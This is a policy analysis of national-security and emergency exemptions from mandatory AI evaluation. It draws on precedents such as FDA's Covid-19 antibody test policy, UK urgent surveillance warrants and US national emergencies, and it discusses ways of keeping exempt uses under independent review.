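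## How have similar exemptions worked in other fields?

Most exemptions in AI rules are less than three years old, and officials have published few figures on their use. Similar exemptions in other fields have longer records. American health regulators once let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests before any official review. British investigators can begin urgent surveillance and get a judge's decision afterwards. Arms control has two national-security exceptions to inspection, and American presidents can keep a national emergency in force by renewing it every year. The relevance of each exemption to AI depends on how close the comparison is.

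### Covid-19 antibody tests in the United States

An antibody test checks blood for signs of a past infection. In spring 2020 governments and employers hoped such tests would show who could safely return to work, and some considered "immunity passports" for people who tested positive.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical test before a company may sell it. In a declared emergency it can authorise a test faster and on less evidence. On 16 March 2020 the FDA stopped requiring even this emergency authorisation before antibody tests could be sold. A company could start selling once it had checked the test's accuracy itself, notified the agency and stated on the label that the FDA had not reviewed the test. It did not have to send the agency its data, and the policy set no date by which it had to apply for authorisation.

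The FDA was under pressure to move quickly. An earlier Covid-19 test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had proved unreliable, and critics blamed the federal government for the lost time. The law firm Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) reports that many observers saw the March policy as an overcorrection for that failure.

Companies responded at once. By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA they were selling antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. Quality varied widely among the dozen tests that a team led from the University of California, San Francisco compared that spring. Some gave no false positives on blood taken before the pandemic, while the worst gave them on about 16 per cent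 of samples.

Errors on that scale matter a great deal when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected. The worst of those tests would give false positives to about 150 of the other 950, so at least three-quarters of its positive results would be wrong. A person could not learn this from a single positive result, just as a police officer cannot judge a face-recognition system from one match.

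In April the FDA warned health workers not to rely on antibody tests alone to diagnose an infection. On 4 May it reversed its March policy. Companies now had ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data, and their tests had to reach a minimum accuracy. Announcing the change in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, FDA officials Shah and Shuren described the agency's approach as a balance of risks and benefits. They also defended the March policy, saying that early tests had helped researchers begin to estimate how far the virus had spread.

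The exemption had lasted seven weeks, but the FDA was still dealing with its effects in 2021. The agency worked with the National Institutes of Health and other federal bodies to measure the tests' accuracy. Fierce Biotech, a trade publication, reports that the federal government had never before evaluated a diagnostic product itself to inform FDA decisions. By February 2021, according to Quartz, the FDA had dropped 225 tests that fell short of its standards, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on an import inspection list. Many of the 225 tests had probably never had emergency authorisation, since the March policy did not require it, although Quartz describes them as having lost it.

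That month Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for devices and diagnostics, published their own assessment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) summarises it as an admission that the agency had ended up with many tests that did not work well. The trade publication MD+DI quotes them as saying that the policy "was flawed" and that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed sales before review even within the original limits. They accepted that other factors may have drawn bad products to the market, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". They also called for national and international arrangements to gather and share evidence in future emergencies, according to extracts reprinted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*.

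In the same weeks, the FDA also let companies sell molecular tests, which detect a current infection, before authorisation, but it expected them to apply, with their data, within 15 business days. According to BioSpace, Shuren and Stenzel wrote that what happened with antibody tests differed from their experience with other commercial tests. The deadline probably explains some of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because molecular tests mostly need laboratory equipment, while almost anyone could import cheap antibody strips.

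The comparison with AI is closest for products that many companies sell to civilian buyers. In these cases too, the seller may be the only one who has checked the product, and the buyer sees individual results but not error rates. Because the EU has postponed its testing duties, companies can similarly sell products for a time without mandatory evaluation, although existing product and data-protection law still applies.

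The antibody-test case is a weaker guide to security uses. Any university laboratory could buy a test and check it against stored blood within days, and reporters could publish the results. Nobody outside government can do that with a classified system. For some AI tools, such as one that predicts who may become a terrorist, there are also no known right answers to check against. A poor AI system could therefore stay in use much longer than a poor antibody test did, though it might affect fewer people if only one agency used it.

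### Urgent surveillance warrants in the United Kingdom

British agencies need a warrant to intercept someone's communications or to hack a phone or computer, which the law calls "equipment interference". A minister or police chief issues the warrant, but an independent Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it first. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this the "double-lock".

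In an urgent case, the warrant can take effect before a judge has seen it. Under *Part 5 Equipment interference* of the Act, whoever issued the warrant must inform a Judicial Commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after it was issued to approve or refuse it. A warrant issued on a Friday could run until the following Wednesday without a judge's approval, or longer over a public holiday. The interception rules work the same way, although the official text of *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications* also shows an amended limit of nine working days.

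Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, if the judge refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The judge may order the agency to destroy what it has collected, or may let it keep some of the material on conditions. The EU's rule on live face recognition is stricter on this point because it requires deletion after every refusal. Under the British Act, whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, and the official who issued the warrant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to reconsider.

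The commissioner's office, IPCO, publishes yearly figures. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives these numbers for the two main powers:

| Power | Warrants authorised in 2024 | Of which urgent | Refusals, urgent or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) | 8 |

Urgent warrants were a minority but not rare, particularly for hacking. The statistics do not separate refusals of urgent warrants from other refusals. Even if all nine refusals had concerned urgent warrants, judges would have refused only about 1 per cent of them.

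A low refusal rate could mean that agencies use the urgent route responsibly or that judges defer to them. IPCO's other figures give some support to the first explanation. Judges asked for more information in 93 cases in 2024 across all the powers they review, and in most of these the agency supplied enough or revised its application. An agency that expects such questions has a reason to prepare its case properly. But a revised application protects people less once surveillance has begun. A judge who reads about a hacking operation two days after it started may also find it hard to call the operation unnecessary, especially if it produced something useful.

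The urgent share has also grown. In 2016, under the previous law, 67 of 3,007 interception warrants were urgent, or about 2 per cent. At that time, officials used the urgent procedure for cases such as an imminent threat to life, a large drug delivery due within 24 hours or a unique chance to obtain vital intelligence. The figures are not fully comparable, because no judge approved ordinary warrants then and "urgent" meant that a senior official had signed on behalf of a minister. Some of the increase may come from the double-lock itself, since the extra step makes the ordinary procedure too slow for more cases.

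Better evidence of inflated urgency comes from elsewhere in IPCO's work. The office reported that public authorities were marking more and more requests for communications metadata with a priority grade intended only for urgent operational needs. IPCO noticed the trend because it receives the requests itself, and it had to raise the matter with the authorities because the requests were straining its resources. It oversees some 600 public authorities, and its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before.

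British urgent warrants are probably the closest of these precedents to emergency police use of AI. In both, a public body can begin an intrusive search before a judge decides whether it was justified. The British system has two advantages. Its deadline applies to the judge's decision, whereas the EU's 24-hour deadline applies only to the police request, and its published figures count urgent cases separately.

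But a judge who approves a warrant decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, not whether the technology works. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes an example from the commissioner's report for 2025. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, used a method for finding unknown suspects that proved unreliable for one internet application. The method wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism, and officers detained members of the public in five stops at ports or airports, downloading data from their devices and taking biometric data. IPCO found that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A judge reading a suspect's file would have been even less likely to notice it.

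In 2024, IPCO defined which AI tools fall within its remit, including those that analyse intercepted data, and its inspectors now use that definition. IPCO focuses on intrusion into privacy, so its oversight does not replace technical testing.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. The treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, but their fuel is hard to inspect because it may spend decades inside a sealed reactor at sea, and the reactor's design is a military secret.

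The standard safeguards agreement therefore contains an exemption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* traces it to paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model text, the basis for all such agreements with these countries. VCDNP (2021), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the government must tell the IAEA that it wants to use the exemption and make clear that it will not use the material for weapons. It must also conclude an arrangement with the agency. Safeguards stop only while the material is in the permitted military use, and resume as soon as it returns to peaceful use. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* stresses that the exemption is not automatic and does not cover a facility merely because it is military.

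Governments have almost never used it. Canada opened talks in the late 1980s but abandoned its submarine project before reaching an arrangement, and when the Arms Control Association looked, it found no other country that had invoked the paragraph. Two more countries have since begun talks. Brazil is building its own nuclear submarine, and the IAEA (2024) reported that it had presented a first proposal there in late 2022, meant to protect sensitive information while still assuring that the fuel would not be diverted. Brazil sent preliminary details of its planned facilities in May 2023.

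Australia's case is more contentious. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain will supply it with submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Critics estimate that the project will need two tonnes or more, enough in principle for dozens of bombs. In March 2025 the UK government told the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that supervises the agency, that it would receive Australia's arrangement once officials had agreed it (UK government, 2025). The board would then take "appropriate action", which leaves open whether it must approve the terms.

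China has led the opposition and has repeatedly put the matter on the board's agenda. In September the UK government (2025) objected, without naming China, that one member state was implying a breach where none existed. In November the UK government (2025) added that every country has a right to discuss its safeguards with the IAEA bilaterally and in confidence, and promised "a robust package of verification measures". Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, was unconvinced, writing in February that little was known about the technical terms beyond the three partners' early claims that they would define and interpret the exemption themselves.

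China has its own strategic reasons to oppose AUKUS, but others also worry about the precedent. Some experts told the Arms Control Association that the pact might encourage other countries to seek nuclear-powered submarines, and in late 2025 the United States agreed to support South Korea's plans for them. South Korea had wanted such submarines for years, so AUKUS may have had little effect on its ambitions, but it probably made an American refusal harder to justify.

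The exempt party has to negotiate with the inspector, which is the most relevant feature for AI. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an intelligence service applies the national-security exclusion to itself and need not tell anyone. The physical comparison between uranium and AI models is much weaker. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a kilogram in a submarine cannot also be in a laboratory. An agency that takes an AI model into a classified network leaves the original in place and can make more copies, so inspectors could not track the model by counting what went in and out.

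### Refusing a chemical-weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, but it can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter. A three-quarters majority of the convention's Executive Council can block an abusive request within 12 hours.

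In the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if it may threaten national security interests. The president alone makes that judgement. The convention has no matching exception, so a refusal could violate the treaty even if American law allows it.

During the convention's first quarter-century, no country requested a challenge inspection in the United States or anywhere else, so no president is known to have used the power against one, and other governments have never had to respond to a refusal. The exemption may still have discouraged requests, because a country that expects a refusal has less reason to ask. But countries might have avoided challenge inspections anyway, because a request amounts to a public accusation of cheating, and a search that finds nothing would embarrass the government that asked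 for it.

Congress added a right to block inspections altogether, even though the convention already had a way to protect secrets during them. AI laws do something similar when they exclude security uses from evaluation even though people with security clearance could do it. The comparison is otherwise limited, because the chemical exemption protects a government from foreign inspectors. Most AI exemptions free an agency from its own country's regulators, who have fewer reasons to exploit what they learn.

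### National emergencies in the United States

An American president who declares a national emergency can use more than a hundred special powers in other laws. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because four old declarations were still in force, the earliest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it by notifying Congress and publishing a notice. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to consider whether to end the emergency.

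The yearly deadline has not kept emergencies short. More than 40 were in force at the end of 2025. President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, in response to the seizure of American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. It has lasted more than 46 years, longer than the 43 years the 1933 emergency had lasted when Congress decided that emergencies had gone on too long.

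Renewal takes little effort, since the notice is usually about a page long and mostly repeats that the threat continues. The check by Congress has been weaker than intended. The law originally let the two houses end an emergency by themselves, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that kind of vote invalid, and Congress changed the law two years later. A resolution to end an emergency now needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued until President Biden ended it in 2021. Congress has succeeded when it met little resistance, as in 2023, when Biden signed its resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency.

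The age of these emergencies does not by itself prove abuse. Most of them support economic sanctions, and under a 1977 law a president needs a declared emergency to impose many kinds of sanction. Ending the Iranian emergency would remove the legal basis for some measures that Congress supports. The list is long partly because of how Congress wrote sanctions law, but presidents are still using a procedure designed for sudden crises to run permanent policy.

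American civilian agencies can likewise renew their AI waivers year after year. Outsiders may find those waivers harder to follow than national emergencies, whose renewals are public, because an agency can sometimes withhold a waiver from the public. An AI system also changes over the years, as do the data and the people it is used on, so a finding about its risks becomes unreliable faster than a finding about a foreign government.

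### Features that went with better and worse results

Who had to act at the deadline mattered more than the deadline itself. Urgent British warrants and American national emergencies both expire, but a warrant stays in force only if someone outside the agency approves it, while the president, who benefits from the emergency, can extend it by signing a notice. British judges rarely refuse, so their record is better evidence that the procedure works than that the scrutiny is strict. Still, agencies have to justify each urgent warrant within days, and the public can see how many there are.

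The antibody episode suggests that it helps to make companies hand over evidence. The worst results came when companies checked their own products, kept the data to themselves and had no later deadline to meet. Companies could also sell molecular tests early but had to submit them for review soon afterwards, and these tests caused the FDA less trouble. Public counts and independent measurements also helped the agency recognise its mistake within weeks, but the yearly notices on emergencies only showed how many there were and did not reduce the number.

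There is little evidence about whether the two arms-control exemptions work. No country has completed an arrangement for submarine fuel, so nobody knows whether inspectors can verify one without learning military secrets, and no request has tested the American power to refuse a chemical inspection. The other two exemptions and the British warrants differ in too many ways, including the products, the threats and the strength of the courts, for their results to establish a general rule.

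## Do exemptions defeat the purpose of mandatory evaluation?

An exemption defeats the purpose of mandatory evaluation if it excludes most of the harm that evaluation could prevent, or if it weakens the checks on everything the rule still covers. Critics argue that the riskiest uses go unevaluated, that exempt systems and suppliers spread into civilian life, that officials and companies gain a reason to label their work as security, and that regulators and the public lose information that would improve the rules. Each argument has a serious reply, though several depend on what replaces the missing evaluation.

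### The riskiest uses escape

Patel and Toomey, two civil-liberties lawyers, wrote in Just Security that a "two-tiered approach" excuses security agencies from basic checks on tools that directly affect people. Most of their examples come from the Department of Homeland Security. In 2020 the department used social media monitoring to compile dossiers on protesters and journalists, and every year it sends police departments thousands of unverified summaries of what it finds online. Internal reviews repeatedly found that such programmes had questionable or "no value". Patel (2023) also told senators in *AI Insight Forum* that there was "scant publicly available evidence" that many security tools work. Agencies may have better evidence in classified files, so her point is only that outsiders can't confirm the tools' value.

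Even a narrow exemption could matter if the exempt uses account for much of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exempt uses make up 5 per cent of AI systems but 40 per cent of the expected harm, and that evaluation prevents half of the harm from the systems it covers. The rule would look nearly complete because it applies to 95 per cent of systems. But it would prevent only 30 per cent of all expected harm, which is half of the remaining 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the exemption.

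The harm that exempt systems could do matters much more than their number, which weakens the defence that exemptions free only a few uses. Vogiatzoglou comes closest to this defence, since she expects the EU exclusion to have a limited effect in practice. The number may not be small either. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites more than 800 unclassified Pentagon AI projects as of 2023. But nobody has measured the exempt share of harm. If it were only 5 per cent, the same as the exempt share of systems, the rule in the illustration would prevent 47.5 per cent of all harm, and the exemption would hardly matter.

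A stronger reply is that security agencies test their own systems. The White House requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for national-security AI. In the illustration, internal tests that prevented a quarter of the harm from exempt systems would raise the total share of harm prevented from 30 to 40 per cent. If they worked as well as the civilian tests, the exemption would not reduce the amount of harm prevented.

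Internal tests do find serious defects. According to Toh and Ayoub, the US Air Force discovered in 2021 that a target-recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time, because its developers had trained it on footage from a different angle. They also cite a report that soldiers recognised a tank 84 per cent of the time, while software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets in images, did so about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow.

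The record is much weaker on whether anyone has to test, or to act on the results:

- The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to go through the senior reviews in its autonomous-weapons directive, then seven years old. Perhaps no weapon had qualified, but the department would not say in 2023 whether this was still true.
- A 2022 review by the Pentagon's own innovation unit found that the department lacked suitable staff or tools to check whether suppliers followed its principles for responsible AI, and so was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".
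- An inspector general found that the managers of an augmented-reality headset had not set basic measures of whether soldiers could tolerate it in battle. A congressman later said that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. The programme had by then cost about $1.5 billion.
- The Pentagon's main testing office oversees 268 weapons systems. After the 2025 cuts, that is nearly six for each member of staff, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also ended its contractor support.

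Toh and Ayoub work for an organisation that campaigns for tighter limits, and they wrote before the White House issued its June 2026 memorandum. The memorandum could help, but EPIC complains that it tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, Guariglia (2026) argues on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the Pentagon is already deploying AI without the rigorous tests and trial periods of earlier administrations. Pointing to internal testing is therefore a good reply in principle, but the American evidence doesn't show that such testing reliably replaces a duty imposed from outside.

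Cheverton and Vogiatzoglou also point to parallel laws, such as the law of armed conflict and data-protection law. These can hold an agency accountable for harm, but apart from weapons reviews, they seldom require anyone to measure a system's error rate beforehand.

Even without a security exemption, a rule might not cover every risky use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that almost no existing model reached that threshold, so military tools built on commercial models fell outside the reporting requirement without needing an exemption.

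### Exempt systems and suppliers spread into civilian use

Cheverton calls exemption boundaries "porous", which is notable because she writes from the defence side. The technical reason, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, is that civilian and military AI are unusually similar. They are mainly concerned about civilian research being used in weapons, but the same similarity would make it easy to adapt a military product for a police force or a bank.

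Low safety standards could spread from military to civilian AI even if no military product were put to civilian use. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for civilian systems, and vice versa. Their main example is nuclear power. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods for deciding how much risk the public should accept from a technology. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West say this work still guides the evaluation of defence and other safety-critical systems. They fear that armed forces will accept AI without any such limit, in the name of a race with China, and that the operators of civilian infrastructure will follow.

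The nuclear example supports the claim that standards spread, but it also weakens the case against separate rules. Starr worked during an arms race and still helped produce strict limits. Civilians then benefited because the limits were strict, regardless of whether they began in a civilian or a military setting. The example also can't show that any civilian regulator has yet relaxed its standards because of military AI.

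Civilian law, such as the EU AI Act, applies as soon as a product has a civilian use, which is the best reply to the concern about military products moving into civilian use. But this works only if regulators notice the transfer and can obtain the design records, and most of the Act's testing duties have yet to start. The reply is even weaker in the United States, where a private company that bought a former military tool would generally have no federal duty to evaluate it. However, Besliu's reporting on EU-funded defence AI did not confirm any such transfer, so these transfers are a plausible risk rather than an established pattern.

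Khlaaf, West and Whittaker suggest that governments may need to separate military AI and personal data from commercial models. The White House has chosen the opposite course, telling agencies in June 2026 to adopt commercial models faster and to set up exchanges through which security agencies can share data and models. A defect in one exempt system could therefore reach many agencies without entering civilian use, and no civilian regulator would have a reason to look for it.

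### A reason to call work security

Governments have already used "national security" to avoid awkward questions. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament finished a year-long inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. The Parliament's *Spyware* reports the committee's conclusion that governments had used such tools against opponents and journalists, and that in Poland they were part of a system "designed to keep the ruling majority and the government in power". An official summary by the Parliament says some member states refused to discuss their spyware, citing national security. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the drafting of the committee's report, said in the ALDE Party's *Renew Europe EU rules needed to stop illegal surveillance* that some governments "falsely invoke" national security. The committee asked for a common legal definition of the term to prevent this.

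Tech Policy Press describes two cases in which governments cited national security to withhold algorithms with no obvious link to it. Serbia introduced automated decisions in its welfare system in 2021, and the government refused when the country's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm. In Spain, the civil-society group Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The country's Supreme Court did not reject the government's security claim and order access until 2025.

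Neither case tests the AI Act's exclusion. Serbia is not in the EU, both governments adopted their systems before the Act, and the disputes were about disclosure rather than testing. The cases show that officials will claim national security when it helps them. But these officials did so without an AI exemption, so abolishing the exemption wouldn't end the practice. Governments also don't always make this claim. By February 2026, Hungary had not claimed that national security justified its use of face recognition against people at banned Pride events.

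American procurement law offers some evidence of how companies respond to exemptions. A 1962 law requires defence contractors to certify their costs on large contracts without enough price competition. Sellers of "commercial" items are exempt, and in the 1990s Congress extended the exemption to military products "of a type" that ordinary customers buy. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine once it counted as commercial. The law also exempts contracts below a certain value, and the parts supplier TransDigm split up contracts to stay below it. These exemptions were not based on national security, and the duty concerned prices, but the companies clearly arranged their sales to qualify for them.

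Vogiatzoglou gives a reason to expect less relabelling under the AI Act. She calls the Act's requirements "very basic", so a company would gain little by avoiding them and could lose its civilian customers. Courts also provide a check, as the Spanish ruling shows, and the EU's highest court accepts a national-security justification only under strict conditions. But Civio waited seven years, and it at least knew that BOSCO existed. A person whom an intelligence service has secretly scored does not know there is anything to challenge. In the invented illustration, if relabelling raised the exempt share of harm from 40 to 50 per cent, the rule would prevent only 25 per cent of all harm.

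### Lost information

Regulators improve tests by comparing the results with later failures. If exempt users report neither, the regulators of similar civilian systems have less to learn from. Toh and Ayoub describe SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that analysed phone records in Pakistan to find terrorism suspects. It identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled to areas where militants were active, and the government put him on a watchlist. A civilian system that uses people's movements to detect fraud or smuggling could make the same kind of mistake, so its designers would benefit from knowing about this one.

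Security agencies may not learn from their mistakes. Toh and Ayoub warn that the military risks repeating lethal errors without independent investigations of how AI-generated intelligence contributes to them. They quote the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who calls the combination of opaque AI and secret agencies a "double black box". Guariglia adds that secrecy stops lawmakers, as well as the public, from finding out when generative AI makes mistakes.

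Even without an exemption, the government can withhold test results from the public. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd wrote that the centre's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the administration's secret testing framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith". These complaints are about secrecy around models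 that the government does test, so a law that ended every exemption but kept all results secret would not address them.

The best reply is that officials can share lessons without revealing secrets. Since 2025 Congress has required the Pentagon to tell its defence committees about waivers of the autonomous-weapons directive, including the reasons and duration. Britain's surveillance commissioner has described publicly how an unreliable GCHQ method wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism. Even the researcher Burak Oktenli, who supports the exemption for open-weight models, wants more openness. He writes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) that the government could publish the categories of ability that concern it without revealing its classified tests.

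Classified testing would still lose some of the benefit of mandatory evaluation, because independent researchers can't repeat the tests, as they could with Covid-19 antibody tests, and the public has to trust whoever has clearance.

### Would any law pass without an exemption?

Defenders of an exemption can concede much of this and still argue that the alternative was no law at all. A rule that prevents 30 per cent of harm is much better than one that never passes. The history of the AI Act gives this argument some weight, since a group of governments led by France refused to give way on national security. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) warns that leaving purely military AI unregulated "can greatly increase geopolitical risks", but considers it unlikely that legislators will bring it under the Act later.

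In the United States, Oktenli makes a related argument about open-weight models. He writes that mandatory tests before release would push the government towards a licensing system, which President Trump has already rejected.

The political argument may show that the AI Act needed some exemption, but it doesn't show that the exemption had to be this wide. The European Commission's first proposal excluded only military uses. Governments vote on such laws by qualified majority, so France could not have blocked the Act without allies. Those allies might have accepted a narrower exemption, such as one that required agencies to keep a confidential record of each exempt use. The negotiating record can't settle this, because a government may be bluffing when it says it will never accept a text.

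Lawmakers can also regulate security uses separately. *Taxonomy to Regulation* suggests a European agreement on military AI, modelled on the AI Act's levels of risk. Congress already writes rules for the Pentagon in its yearly defence acts. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* concludes from one of these acts that governing national-security AI is a matter for Congress and not just the president, although Congress neither ended nor endorsed the broad waivers then in force. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger safeguards in the next act. Although political feasibility is therefore a fair reason to leave security uses out of a civilian law, it is a weak justification for leaving them unregulated.

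### How long should an urgent use wait?

Emergency exemptions raise a different problem, because delaying a system for testing can harm people who need it now. The total harm from a choice is the harm from delay plus the expected harm from defects that the test misses.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each day of delay causes 2 units of harm, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a serious defect, which would cause 500 units of harm if undetected. A full test takes 30 days and catches 60 per cent of such defects. A short test takes 3 days and catches 40 per cent. The short test therefore causes 6 units of harm through delay and leaves an expected 30 units from undetected defects (a 10 per cent chance of a defect, times a 60 per cent chance of missing it, times 500), for a total of 36.

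| Choice | Cost of delay | Defects missed | Total cost if harm is 500 | Total cost if harm is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 100% | 50 | 500 |
| Short test | 6 | 60% | 36 | 306 |
| Full test | 60 | 40% | 80 | 260 |

On these numbers, skipping the test makes sense only if the harm is below 150, and the full test is worth the delay only if the harm is above 2,700. For example, the full test is the worst choice at a harm of 500, even worse than no test, but it is the best choice at 5,000, where no test is by far the worst. A translation tool and an automated weapon could both be needed urgently but warrant very different tests.

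An agency could also start using the system after the short test and finish the full test during use. Suppose it needs the system for 270 days, a defect is equally likely to cause its harm on any of them, and the full test catches everything the short one does. The full test would finish a tenth of the way through that period. The total cost would fall to 27 with harm of 500 and to 216 with harm of 5,000, lower than any choice in the table at each level of harm. This is the best argument for letting urgent uses begin early with a firm deadline for the remaining checks. But it works only if the agency finishes the test and acts on the results, and if the harm doesn't come early. If a defective weapon would strike the wrong target in its first week, finishing the test later would not prevent it, and the total cost with harm of 5,000 would return to 306.

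The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that engineers can fix a defect at once and that tests never give false alarms. It treats every day of delay as equally harmful, although a drone may lose most of its value when the enemy finds a countermeasure. It also adds together losses that fall on different people, since the agency bears much of the harm from delay and the public may bear most of the harm from defects. If the agency makes both estimates, it has a reason to overstate the harm from delay and understate the harm from defects.

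Researchers have built more detailed models of when to release or slow down AI. They concern technology developers rather than police forces or armies, so they offer only loose guidance here:

- *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds that the best waiting period shrinks in steps as delay becomes more costly, and grows when a new model is a bigger advance on the last. An agency might similarly test a wholly new system for longer than a minor update.
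- *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also counts the harm that builds up before release, and whether defenders or adversaries get the technology first.
- *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to pause and learn. Early lessons protect people for longer but lose value as the technology changes, so a thorough test of a system that its supplier updates every month may soon be out of date.
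- *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats delay as partly a benefit, because a slower expansion gives society time to learn about harms and reduce them.

Urgency can justify a shorter test, and occasionally none, but that justification weakens once the agency has had time to finish testing. This counts against a permanent exclusion.

### Which objections would a substitute answer?

The objection that exemptions let the riskiest uses escape evaluation applies only when no other evaluation replaces the civilian one. If a defence or intelligence regulator tested those uses as well as a civilian regulator would, it would prevent the same harm under a different law. Much the same is true of the objection that exemptions lose information, since a regulator with clearance could compare tests with failures and publish the general lessons. The public would still lose some information to secrecy, but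 it would also lose that information if the civilian law covered these uses and kept the results classified.

The incentive to relabel work as national security is harder to remove. If exempt work faced substitute rules as strict as the civilian ones, there would be much less to gain from relabeling it, but the label would still bring secrecy. As long as the user alone decides what counts as national security, nobody else can correct a false claim. This is an objection to excluding national-security work at all, at least in the EU's form, where the user doesn't have to tell anyone that they are relying on the exclusion.

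The spread of military systems into civilian use is also a partial argument against excluding them from civilian law at all. Even a good military test may not cover civilian concerns, such as whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of residents than others. If the developer never collected the data needed to check this, a regulator may be unable to check it years later. But this objection applies only to systems that move into civilian use, and a duty to keep design and test records would address much of it without bringing every military system under civilian law.

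## How can exempt uses be kept under independent review?

Governments already have ways to check secret work from outside the agency doing it. They can give outside reviewers security clearance, or require the agency to get someone else's approval before it acts. They can require reports to legislators, a secret register of systems, or tests whose results stay secret. They can also let each permission expire unless someone makes a fresh finding, or let a reviewer stop a use after it has begun and delete its results. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from surveillance, because few countries have tried any of them on AI.

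### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks argues that official secrecy and the opacity of AI make each other worse. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what an agency does, and because AI is opaque, the agency's own staff may not know why a system made a recommendation. When a strike hits the wrong building, a congressional committee can normally question the analyst who chose it. If a model suggested the target, the analyst may be unable to explain the choice, and the committee may never learn that a model was involved.

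*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book in which Deeks develops the argument. Government lawyers, for example, will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Congress may also have little interest in oversight, since both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for evaluation than opacity because it can prevent outside testers from getting access at all. A tester with access can measure how often a face-recognition system is wrong without understanding how it works, so opacity mostly makes it harder to explain individual decisions and assign blame.

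Deeks relies mainly on Congress. She proposes a statute for high-risk national-security AI, modelled on the covert-action law, with reporting duties and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and wants several agencies to review high-risk tools, as they did for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. Allies, states and technology companies could add some pressure. Patel doubts that companies would, because they have pushed hard for security agencies to adopt AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company may resist but can lose government work by doing so.

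### Reviewers with security clearance

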